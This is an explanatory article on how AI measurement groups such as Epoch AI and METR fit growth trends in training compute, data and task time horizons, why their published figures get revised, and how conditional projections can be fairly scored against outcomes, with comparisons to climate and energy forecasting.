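# How AI trend projections from Epoch AI, METR and similar groups were revised, and how often they were right

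## What AI measurement organisations project, and how a trend becomes a date

Several research organisations outside the AI companies measure how fast AI is changing, the best known being Epoch AI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. They estimate how much computation and text developers use to train a new model and how hard a task the finished model can do, and they publish how fast each figure has grown. Extending one of these growth rates into the future gives a projected date, such as the year when developers will have used up the public stock of human-written text or when an AI system will be able to complete a month-long software project.

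### Who does the measuring

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the organisation began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, and it became a nonprofit after their 2022 paper on computing trends did well. Its main database now covers more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950, and it also tracks benchmark scores, chip sales and data centres. Epoch AI (2026) counted 987,000 website users in 2025, listed a Federal Reserve research note, the *Financial Times* and the International Energy Agency among the sources citing its work, and reported briefing members of the US Congress and British officials. It makes no policy recommendations.

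METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It tries to determine whether developers are on track to lose control of these systems, and it writes for the public, governments and the developers. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete 50% of the time.

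The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. It tests leading models before and after release, in areas such as cyber attacks and the strength of safeguards, and reports to policymakers in the UK and allied countries. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a July 2026 notice, moved it from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office.

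None of the three sells frontier models (the most capable at a given time), but all three need money or model access from the companies that do. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. AISI relies on developers for access to models before release. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI alongside much larger philanthropic grants, and discloses that the organisation holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI says one factor it considers before accepting a partner is whether it will keep full editorial independence.

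METR paid Epoch AI to help build a software benchmark, AISI is among METR's donors, and Epoch AI has consulted for AISI. Because of these ties, agreement between two of them on a trend is somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### From data points to a line

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has the longest record of the quantities these organisations track. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Growth in training compute also illustrates every step a measurement organisation takes to turn scattered estimates into a headline growth rate.

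The analyst first chooses which models to count. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data to May 2024, defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest training runs at its release. Epoch AI's earlier paper used a different definition, which gave a noticeably slower trend. Even with the definition fixed, excluding two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, raises the estimated growth since 2018 from 3.3x to 4.2x a year.

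Next comes the line. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary graph, but its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. So the analyst takes the logarithm of each data point, plots it against the release date and fits a straight line:

log₁₀(quantity) = a + b × (time in years)

The slope b is the number of powers of ten the quantity gains in a year, and the yearly growth factor g is 10 to the power b. A slope of 0.7 means growth of about 5x a year. A straight line assumes a constant growth rate. Epoch AI also tried lines with a kink, lines with a jump and a curve that accelerates without end. None fit notable models as a whole reliably better than the straight line, but a slowdown around 2018 did fit frontier models better. METR tested linear and hyperbolic curves against its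 exponential and found that both fit worse.

Many readers find a doubling time easier to grasp than a yearly factor. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

so 4x a year is a doubling every 6 months, and 5x a year is a doubling every 5.2 months. Published figures often round this. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes growth of 4.4x a year as a doubling "roughly every six months", where the formula gives 5.6. That is harmless in a headline and less harmless when someone runs the rounded figure forward for a decade.

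The fitted rate normally comes with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95% of the time. In a typical example, METR's founding paper on the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Kwa, West and colleagues calculated this range by randomly resampling their data 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. Intervals tend to be wide when there are few data points. When Epoch AI looked only at models released after its previous update in February 2022, it estimated growth of 4.4x a year with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x, which means a doubling time between three and twenty months.

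### From the line to a date

An analyst turns a growth rate into a date by extending the trend line until it reaches either a physical limit, such as the amount of text that exists, or a threshold the analyst chose because it seems important. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human working time, 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Getting from there to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, that is 3.7 years, which gives a date at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues projected mid-2029 because they extended their fitted trend line, and o3 sits above it. With the 143-day doubling time they found for models from 2024 alone, the same calculation gives late 2027, though they had little confidence in a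 trend based on so few models.

An invented example shows how much a projected date depends on the growth rate. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a developer trained its largest model on 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2025, and the world holds 1,000 trillion usable tokens. The developer would run out of usable tokens once its dataset had grown 100-fold.

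| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Runs out of 1,000 trillion tokens | Runs out of 2,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | May 2036 | January 2038 |
| 2x | 12 months | August 2031 | August 2032 |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | January 2030 | October 2030 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | March 2029 | October 2029 |

An analyst who measured a rate of 2x, plus or minus 0.5, would have to report a range from the start of 2030 to the spring of 2036. The range is lopsided because the true date comes nearly five years later than projected if the analyst overestimated the rate by 0.5, but only a year and a half earlier if they underestimated it by the same amount.

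An error in the limit moves the projected date much less than an error in the growth rate. If the world holds twice as much text as the analyst thought, the date moves back by one doubling time, however far away it was. An error in the rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait, so its effect is larger for more distant dates. Someone checking an old projection that missed should therefore usually look at the growth rate before the limit.

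Epoch AI has run a version of this check on real models. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with about 3×10²³ FLOP, and extended the trend to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5x gives 3×10²⁵, while Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10²⁵. However, the data behind the 4x and 5x rates included GPT-4 itself, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. When restricted to models from before GPT-3, the same method gave growth rates between 3x and 7x a year. Over less than three years, those two rates lead to projections that differ by a factor of about eleven. GPT-4 falls within that range, but so would many other possible models.

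### Trends, projections and forecasts

A measured trend is a growth rate fitted to past data and is not by itself a forecast. For example, Epoch AI reports on its trends page that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020.

A conditional projection depends on a stated assumption, usually that the past trend continues. In the revised abstract of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues project that if current trends in language-model development continue, developers will be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

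A forecast is what its author expects to happen, all things considered. For example, an analyst might forecast that power shortages will limit the growth of training compute to 3x a year by 2028.

The documents don't always keep to these definitions. Epoch AI described its 4–5x a year as a projection when it recommended the rate as a baseline for expectations "before taking into account additional considerations such as possible bottlenecks or speed-ups". But the same article called the rate "likely to hold in the near future, absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs", which is at least partly a forecast. Kwa and colleagues introduced their one-month date with the word "forecast", then cautioned that real forecasts would have larger errors than their "naive extrapolation". They said most of their uncertainty came from future changes to the trend and from the gap between test tasks and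 real work, but their plotted range of dates covers neither. If a newspaper prints only the year, without the condition and the caution attached to it, readers will take it for a forecast by METR.

Published estimates also change after publication. A revision is any such change, whatever the reason. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated its recent models; in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) the long-run doubling time came out at 196 days on the new tasks, exactly where it stood on the old ones, once METR had filled in three early models from the old set. (The 207 days in the paper had become 196 by then. METR describes both as about seven months.)

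A correction is a revision that fixes a mistake. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists one dated 3 March 2026, for an error in regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme.

A vintage is an estimate as it stood on a given date. One Epoch AI summary puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the Epoch AI trends page, as updated on 5 November 2026, puts it at 1.5 million. Both figures can be right for their dates, but it is wrong to quote the smaller one as current. It is also wrong to mark down a 2024 projection for not using 2026 data.

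### What a judge of the record has to settle

Scoring these organisations takes more than lining up old dates against the calendar. A fair judge has to answer, roughly in this order:

1. What did the organisation claim, in which vintage, and what caused each later change? This can be awkward even within one document. Kwa and colleagues have their one-month range ending in mid-2031 in the introduction and in mid-2030 in the discussion.
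2. Did the stated condition hold, and can anyone observe the outcome? METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so at present it could not confirm a 167-hour horizon if a model had one.
3. What happened to each quantity: the stock of text, frontier training compute, the time horizon, and then cyber skills, algorithmic efficiency, prices and overall capability?
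4. Does a trend on test tasks carry over to real work?
5. Did other forecasters do any better on the same questions?
6. Where did the old figures go in the news and in policy after their authors had replaced them?
7. Did revising in the open earn these organisations trust or cost them some?
8. How many of the projections held, how many missed, and how many can nobody score yet, or ever?

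## Establishing what was claimed and why it was revised

The headline version of a claim usually leaves out details needed to judge whether it came true, so anyone checking it has to read the original document. Explaining why the figure later changed requires rerunning the old calculations or finding someone who has.

### Writing down the claim

A claim record lists seven things that a judge copies from the full document before checking what happened. The table shows one for the 2022 projection by Villalobos and colleagues that AI developers would soon use up the world's high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages.

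| Entry | The 2022 projection | Where it usually drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of different words in the largest language training set, against the stock of high-quality text | Headline, which shortens it to "data" |
| Population | Language models in Epoch AI's collection of training datasets | Chart, where the dots come without the rule for including them |
| Condition | Current trends in data use and production continue, with no major gains in data efficiency | Abstract |
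| Central value | Mid-2024 from past dataset growth, early 2024 from projected computing power | Abstract, which gives only a latest date |
| Interval and level | Mid-2023 to autumn 2025 at 90%, from past dataset growth | Press release, which may keep the range and lose the percentage |
| Publication date | Submitted 26 October 2022, announced 10 November | Citation |
| What would show it wrong | Not stated. A fair test: in autumn 2025 the largest training set is still smaller than the stock | Often missing from the original too |

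Omitting the condition does the most damage, because it turns a conditional projection into a forecast. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues wrote in a post announcing *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) that all the paper's conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions". They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. The paper's abstract gave the date, "likely before 2026", without the condition.

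The percentage attached to an interval matters because a forecaster with well-calibrated 80% intervals should miss four times as often as one with 95% intervals. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published a new range of 2026 to 2032 and described it as an 80% interval in the body of their post. The summary line at the top of the post and the paper's abstract both omit the percentage, so a reader of either could easily hold the forecasters to a stricter standard than they set themselves.

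The 2022 paper gives different dates for when high-quality text would run out, with "before 2026" in the abstract, between 2023 and 2027 in the list of key takeaways, and "by 2026" in the conclusion. Two years later the same researchers recalled having predicted 2024. If the text had run out in late 2026, the projection would have been right by the takeaways and wrong by the abstract. The paper's table of results is the best version to record, since only the table gives a central value, a range and a percentage together. Anyone judging the projection should note the other wordings beside it.

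The quantity itself is easy to misread. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) lists as a common misinterpretation the belief that a time horizon is how long an AI can work independently. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Units can also change between versions. The 2022 data paper counts words, while its 2024 successor counts tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word each.

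### Finding the original version

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive. According to its policy page, *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv permanently keeps every version of a paper under one identifying number. Readers who look up that number without specifying a version see the latest one. Authors can update a paper years later, and even change its title and list of authors, without changing its number.

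Citing Epoch AI's data paper by its bare arXiv number can mislead. The number begins with 2211, for November 2022, but the record now opens on the 2024 version, which the same six researchers rewrote around a different quantity (all usable public human text) and a later projected date. A footnote that cites "Villalobos et al., 2022" with the bare number could therefore mean either projection, and a reader who follows it will find the 2024 one. Some copies of the record show the 2022 title and abstract under the same bare number, including an HTML mirror of arXiv and the page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

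The titles of the 2022 and 2024 papers both start with "Will we run out of data?", but the 2022 paper lists Jaime Sevilla as second author and the 2024 paper lists Anson Ho. To avoid confusion, a writer can cite the later projection from the conference paper, which Villalobos et al. (2024) published as *Position*. A citation of the earlier projection needs the version number.

METR's founding paper has a milder form of the same problem. Kwa and colleagues posted two versions in March 2025 and a third in February 2026. The abstract on the current record projects that AI will automate many month-long software tasks "within 5 years", which means by March 2030 if counted from the first version and by February 2031 if counted from the latest. The abstract in the conference listing gives the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 as the headline result, although METR did not have o3 on its charts until April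 2025, a month after the paper first appeared.

Earlier versions of web pages are harder to recover than those of papers, because the pages' owners often overwrite them. A dated update log helps, and METR's goes back to March 2025. METR also publishes its code and raw data, including the results for both the 2025 and 2026 sets of tasks, so an outsider can rebuild either set of estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* is less useful because it covers changes to the documentation, such as a clearer rule in May 2025 for which models count as frontier, but not changes to individual figures.

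According to *Database updates*, Epoch AI updates its downloadable data file every day. Its staff add older models when they later identify them as notable, and they sometimes fill in a model's training compute long after adding the model. Someone who downloads the file today and deletes the models released after 2023 will therefore not get the data that Epoch AI had at the end of 2023.

For vintages like these, the judge needs a saved copy, either from a researcher who downloaded the file at the time or from a web archive. Old copies can also reveal changes that nobody announced. On an older page from Epoch AI's former web address, a model counts as notable if it has many citations, improves on the state of the art, or is historically important. The current page adds two more criteria, over a million monthly users and a development cost of over a million dollars. Epoch AI may have changed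 which models it counts, or the older page may have left some criteria out.

Government statisticians deal with this problem by deliberately archiving earlier figures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built a free public database of economic figures as first released and their later revisions. *A framework for recording and communicating revisions* (Tebrake, 2019) recommends that statistical agencies save a copy of their database after every release and label each copy with its date and the type of revision. METR's practice is closer to this than Epoch AI's.

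### Five reasons a figure changes

Once the judge has the old and new figures, the next step is to find out why they differ. Each possible cause has its own test, which changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Developers release new models, or someone finds an older one | Run the old method on the new data |
| Changed population or definition | The analyst stops counting game-playing systems | Change only the rule for inclusion and rerun on the old data |
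| Changed method | The analyst fits the line to recent years only | Run the new method on the old data |
| Repaired error | Someone typed a value wrongly | Fix only the mistake and rerun |
| Real change in the world | Developers start to scale up faster | Apply one method and one definition to the earlier and later years separately |

Statisticians make similar distinctions. The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, distinguishes routine revisions, mostly due to late survey responses, from major ones caused by new definitions and methods. Tebrake divides a hypothetical $10 billion revision to a country's GDP by cause: $5 billion from counting an activity that the old figure left out, $2 billion from a better method, $2 billion from a new survey and $1 billion from a new accounting rule.

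His list of causes omits real changes in the world, because GDP for 2019 is fixed once 2019 ends. But the growth rate of AI training compute "since 2020" covers a longer period with each update. It can therefore change because developers changed their behaviour, which is the cause readers care about most.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation records the computing power used by one chatbot and one game-playing system each year from 2020 to 2025. The chatbots use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units from 2020 to 2023, then 32 in 2024 and 128 in 2025. The game-playing systems use 8 units every year.

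In early 2024 the organisation fits a line to the logarithms of all eight figures and announces that computing power doubles every 34 months. In early 2026 it announces a doubling time of 7 months, and a newspaper reports that AI is growing five times faster than before. Between the two announcements, though, the organisation made four changes:

- It corrected the 2023 chatbot, which someone had entered as 4 units instead of 8.
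- It stopped counting game-playing systems.
- It began fitting the line to the latest four years only.
- It added the systems from 2024 and 2025.

The judge corrects the typing mistake first and leaves everything else alone. The doubling time falls from 34 months to 24, so the mistake alone accounts for ten months of the revision. With the mistake out of the way, the judge runs the old and new rules on the old and new data:

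| | Systems to 2023 | Systems to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules (both kinds, all years) | 24 months | 17.5 months |
| New rules (chatbots only, latest four years) | 12 months | 7.1 months |

The new systems and the new rules each shorten the doubling time on their own. On the old data, the new rules cut it from 24 months to 12. That fall comes entirely from dropping the game-playing systems, because the old data cover only four years and so fitting only the latest four changes nothing. On the data to 2025, the four-year rule shortens the doubling time for chatbots alone from 8.8 months, measured over all six years, to 7.1 months.

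To check whether growth itself changed, the judge compares chatbots before and after 2023. The number of units they used doubled every 12 months up to 2023 and every 6 months afterwards. Growth sped up by a factor of two, but the published doubling time shortened by a factor of nearly five. If the trend had not changed, and the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 had used 16 and 32 units, the published doubling time would still have fallen from 34 months to 12.

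### Why causes mix

The table also shows why it is often impossible to say what share of a revision each cause explains. Adding the new systems shortens the doubling time by 27% under the old rules and 41% under the new ones. Neither percentage is more correct, so a judge should report both.

When METR changed both its tasks and the software that runs them, it also tested each change separately. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with the old tasks and software, 78 with only the software changed, and 116 with only the tasks changed. If the two effects simply multiplied, changing both would have given about 96 minutes, but the actual result was 119. Some of the gap is probably chance, because a model's results vary between runs.

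It can also be hard to tell a corrected error from a changed method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that removing a faulty setting in March 2026 lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20%, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower them by up to 35%. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it corrected a mistake. A choice is an error if its author would not defend it, and METR did not defend the faulty setting.

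### "The estimate changed" and "the trend changed"

A revised growth rate can mean that AI progress sped up or slowed down, or that the analyst now estimates the same progress differently. Comparing estimates for the same models before and after a revision helps to distinguish these. When METR moved to its new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Both versions date from 2023 and had not become less capable, so this part of the revision was a change in the estimate. It still made the measured trend steeper, because a trend line that starts lower has to climb faster to reach the same point. METR acknowledged that the new tasks had brought a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

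Even readers who know the data well can miss this distinction. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took an update from METR as confirmation that time horizons were growing about 10x a year instead of 3.3x. It also said that the speed-up could be an artifact of which tasks METR chooses to measure.

Changing the method can also move a projected date by years, even without new data. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analyst refitted METR's public results and found four growth curves that matched them equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 95% range for reaching a time horizon of 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033. With one of the accelerating curves, it ran from July 2028 to March 2032.

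Sometimes the old data or the old method needed for a rerun is missing. The judge can then only record the author's explanation and mark it as untested. Villalobos and colleagues, for example, attribute their move from 2024 to 2028 to a new method and two research findings about training data, but they do not say in their post how much of the four-year shift each one accounts for.

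## Scoring a projection that depends on conditions

Anyone with the original wording of a projection can compare it with what happened, but researchers disagree about how to score one that came with a condition. Suppose an analyst projects that a developer will train a model of a certain size by 2027 if spending triples every year. Spending only doubles each year, and 2027 passes without the model. Some researchers would say the analyst made no mistake, and others that the analyst was wrong and is using the condition as an excuse.

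### Is a conditional projection a forecast?

Some people argue that a projection shouldn't be scored if its condition wasn't met. An analyst who states what will happen if spending triples has said nothing about what will happen if it doubles, so the outcome can't contradict them. The analyst may also know no more than anyone else about whether the condition will hold. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that climate scientists can't be expected to predict emissions accurately, because emissions depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, similarly describes its yearly projections as "not statements of what will happen" in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026).

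A projection describes what could happen under certain conditions, as a contributor to Physics Today, an American physics magazine, pointed out. The contributor also wrote that a prediction implies certainty, which is too strong, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither conditional nor certain. Conditional projections have a use that forecasts lack. Health officials deciding whether to offer a vaccine need one projection with the vaccine and one without, and the difference between the two can guide them even if neither comes true.

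One argument for treating a projection as a forecast is that people use it as one. *Dimensions of global population projections* says many users of population figures want a single "best-guess" path, and an organisation that publishes one central date gives its readers such a path. Another argument is that the analyst chose the condition from many possible ones and would be unlikely to build a headline on one that seemed far-fetched. A third is that no outcome can count against the claim if nobody checks the condition. A review of population statistics, *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, calls projections the "less accountable cousins" of forecasts.

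In *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, Briggs (2014), who was affiliated with the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a bad forecast implies a flawed model, even if its author calls it a projection. He cited a survey that found climate scientists confused about the terms. About 29% of respondents associated "projection" with probable developments, which is closer to what most people mean by a forecast.

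This side is right about headlines that give dates, because a range printed without its conditions is in effect a forecast. But Briggs's inference that a bad forecast means a flawed model doesn't always hold, and the history of climate projections has a well-known counterexample.

### How climate scientists separated two kinds of error

A projection of global temperature can miss because its model has the physics wrong or because its author assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues tested for each source of error separately. They collected projections published since 1970 that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. Their main analysis follows 17 of them from publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection.

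They first compared projected and observed warming over time, which treats the projection as a forecast. They then compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. This adjusts for wrong assumptions about emissions. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between projected and observed values included zero.

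| | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |
| Average skill score | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The skill score compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast that assumes no change. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than the no-change forecast scores 0.

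The counterexample to Briggs is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Senate that year. Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible, projected warming about 54% faster than what occurred, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty. This adjustment raises the scenario's skill score from 0.48 to 0.79, so the model was reasonably good even though the forecast was poor.

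The adjustment can also show that a projection was accurate by luck. Several climate models from the 1970s left out the oceans' slow uptake of heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too small. The two errors largely cancelled. A 1970 projection by Mitchell scored 0.91 on warming over time but only 0.41 on warming for a given forcing.

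These losses explain why the average skill score stayed at 0.69 while the number of consistent projections rose from 10 to 14. Some of that rise probably also came from the added uncertainty about past forcing, which makes the test easier to pass.

Hansen's Scenario C used the same model as Scenario B but assumed that forcing would stop rising after about 2000, and it failed the adjusted test. The adjustment is unreliable for such a scenario because it assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. That is roughly true when forcing rises steadily, but not when it levels off, because the oceans warm slowly.

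### An agency that grades its own projections

EIA reviews its own record every few years. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compared projections going back to 1994 with what happened, for 31 measures such as coal use and electricity prices. Projections for 20 of the 31 were too high more often than too low. Projections of total energy consumption were off by 9.2% on average. Projections of electricity from coal, which the review covers from 2007, were too high 98% of the time. Projections of solar power were off by 46% on average, mostly because they were too low.

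EIA attributes much of this to a condition of its main projection, which assumes that current laws stay as they are and that policies with an end date expire. Tax credits for wind and solar had end dates, but lawmakers extended them several times, so the projections were too low. EIA calls biases of this kind "a feature of the case design".

That is a fair explanation, and a projection under current law helps someone weighing a new law. But if a condition fails in the same direction for 15 years, readers can predict the error, and an agency that keeps the condition should tell them which way the result is likely to be wrong. EIA does this in its reviews.

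EIA doesn't take Hausfather and colleagues' second step. It names oil prices and economic growth, both inputs from outside its model, as two main sources of error. But its averages compare the original projections with the outcomes, without rerunning the model on actual oil prices and growth, so a reader can't tell how much of a miss came from the model.

The latest review, from March 2026, replaces the summary table of average errors with charts, though EIA also released a larger file of old projections that outsiders can use to score them. In its 2022 disclaimer, the agency described its projections as what it believed "would happen" under its assumptions. The 2026 disclaimer changed this to what "could happen", which hardly any outcome could contradict.

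### Checking the condition

The judge should first decide whether the projection has a condition that anyone can check separately. "If spending triples every year" is one, because spending figures exist apart from figures for computing power. "If current trends continue" often isn't, because the trend is what the analyst projected. If that counted as a condition, any missed date could be excused on the grounds that the trend didn't continue. A judge should treat a condition like this as part of the claim.

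Many AI projections mix the two kinds. If the 2022 projection about running out of text turns out to be wrong, only its condition about data efficiency can justify not counting it as a miss.

Next, the judge decides how closely reality must match the condition, ideally before looking at the outcome. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, had to do this for a project in which several teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. Each round covered four scenarios with different assumptions about factors such as vaccination and new variants. In half of the 14 published rounds, a variant that nobody had planned for became dominant before the projection period ended.

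Howerton and colleagues discarded every week after such a variant reached half of US cases, which removed 20% of the projected weeks. In the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenarios closest to what had happened with vaccination and variants, which made up 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week.

They also pointed out that choosing a scenario after the fact because it matched reality gives it an advantage over an ordinary forecast, whose author had only one attempt. The scenarios with the most realistic assumptions produced the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with worse assumptions did at least as well, so some projections were probably right for the wrong reasons.

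### Testing the rate and the date

If the condition held, the judge measures the growth rate again, using only data from after the projection's publication, and compares it with the projected rate. The judge may have to wait for enough data. Hausfather and colleagues left the 2007 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change out of their main analysis because ten years of data were too few to draw firm conclusions. AI trends move faster, but a year may bring only a handful of leading models. A projection with a wide range is also hard to prove wrong. Epoch AI once put yearly growth between 1.5x and 11.8x, a range consistent with almost any result.

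A fair test of a date or a future value therefore has to penalise vagueness as well as error. The interval score does both. For a central interval from l to u at level 1 − α (so α is 0.2 for an 80% interval), the score is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

If the outcome falls inside the interval, the second term is zero and the score is the width. Lower scores are better. The multiplier 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval, so a miss of the same size adds a larger penalty when the author claimed more confidence. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use scores of this type. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* has a version that averages over several intervals and breaks the result into penalties for width,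 guessing too high and guessing too low.

Suppose Ana gives an 80% interval of 2027 to 2031 for some event, and Ben gives 2024 to 2036. Each date means the start of that year.

| Event happens in | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4 | 12 |
| 2032 | 14 | 12 |
| 2034 | 34 | 12 |

Ana wins if the event happens when she expected, and loses if it comes a year or more after her interval ends. Neither of them can improve their expected score by exaggerating or hiding their confidence. If Ana moves the end of her interval one month later, she adds one month to her score, but reduces it by ten months if the event happens after the new end. The change is worth making only if she thinks the chance of the event coming that late is above 10%. She therefore does best to end the interval where she believes there is a 10% chance that the event comes later, which is what an 80% interval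 is supposed to mean.

A judge can sometimes use the score before the event happens. If the event hasn't happened by 2033, Ana's score is already at least 24, and it will grow by ten for each further year without the event. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as training compute, the formula works better on logarithms. Otherwise it penalizes a projection that is ten times too high far more than one that is ten times too low.

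### Comparing with a baseline

A score means little without a simple rule's score to compare it with. Howerton and colleagues compared the teams' combined projections with the assumption that cases, hospital admissions and deaths would stay at their current levels. The combined projections had a 46% lower penalty for cases, 39% lower for admissions and 58% lower for deaths. They did worse than forecasts that other modellers made only four weeks ahead, but those forecasts used more recent data.

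A forecast of no change is too easy a baseline for AI trends. Suppose an analyst projects growth of 8x a year and actual growth is 4x. After three years the projection is eight times too high, but measured in powers of ten it still has a skill score of 0.5 against no change, because its error is half the actual growth. A better baseline is the growth rate from an older paper. If the analyst's new estimate can't beat the old one, the new data did not improve the projection.

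### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The outcome fell inside the stated interval, and any separate condition was met or the judge has put in the actual inputs |
| Missed | The outcome fell outside the interval on the same terms, or the interval ended and the event still hasn't happened |
| Open | The interval hasn't ended and the event hasn't happened |
| Unscorable | Nobody can observe the outcome, or a separate condition failed and there is no way to put in the actual inputs |

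When a projection gives a date but no interval, the judge has to choose how large an error to accept and state that choice. The judge should also record whether the headline date came true, even if the conditional projection "held", since many readers will have planned around the date. One verdict is weak evidence of an author's reliability, because even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals miss one time in five on average.

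### One projection scored both ways

In a hypothetical example, the largest training run at the start of 2022 cost $10 million and used 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst multiplies growth in spending by growth in FLOP per dollar to project the size of the largest run at the start of 2025. The analyst gives an 80% interval from half to twice the central figure and states that the projection assumes spending triples each year. Spending then only doubles each year.

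| | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 3x | 2x |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4.5x | 3.2x |
| Largest run, start of 2025 | 9.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| First run of 10²⁶ FLOP | January 2025 | December 2025 |

To rescore the projection, the judge replaces the assumed spending with the actual spending and keeps the analyst's 1.5x a year for growth in FLOP per dollar. Projected compute then grows 3x a year, or 27-fold in three years.

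| | As a forecast | With actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure | 9.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 80% interval | 4.6×10²⁵ to 1.8×10²⁶ | 1.4×10²⁵ to 5.4×10²⁵ |
| Actual figure of 3.3×10²⁵ | Below the interval | Inside the interval |
| Interval score, in powers of ten | 2.03 | 0.60 |
| Date of first 10²⁶ FLOP run | 11 months too early | 3 months too late |

The conditional projection held because the analyst was nearly right about hardware, the part the analyst claimed to know. The headline date was wrong by almost a year, and a government that planned around it would have prepared too early. If the analyst had published only the overall rate of 4.5x a year "if current trends continue", scorers would have had no spending figure to replace with the actual one, and they would have scored the projection as missed.

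The judge should not also replace the projected growth of FLOP per dollar with the actual growth. That gives exactly 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, but the match follows from arithmetic and doesn't test the projection. The projection's interval could fairly be reused because it covered only uncertainty about hardware. If it had also covered uncertainty about spending, the judge would have had to narrow it, since developers' spending was known by 2025.

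### Three ways to misread the score

Overlapping projections aren't independent successes or failures. The 17 climate projections come from 14 publications, and three of the 17 are scenarios that Hansen and colleagues ran on one model in 1988. In the energy reviews, the 2008 financial crisis slowed the economy and helped push energy use below what many yearly editions had projected. If an organisation publishes a new date for the same event every year for five years, and the event comes later than all five dates, that is closer to one mistake than to five. The same caution applies to a run of successes.

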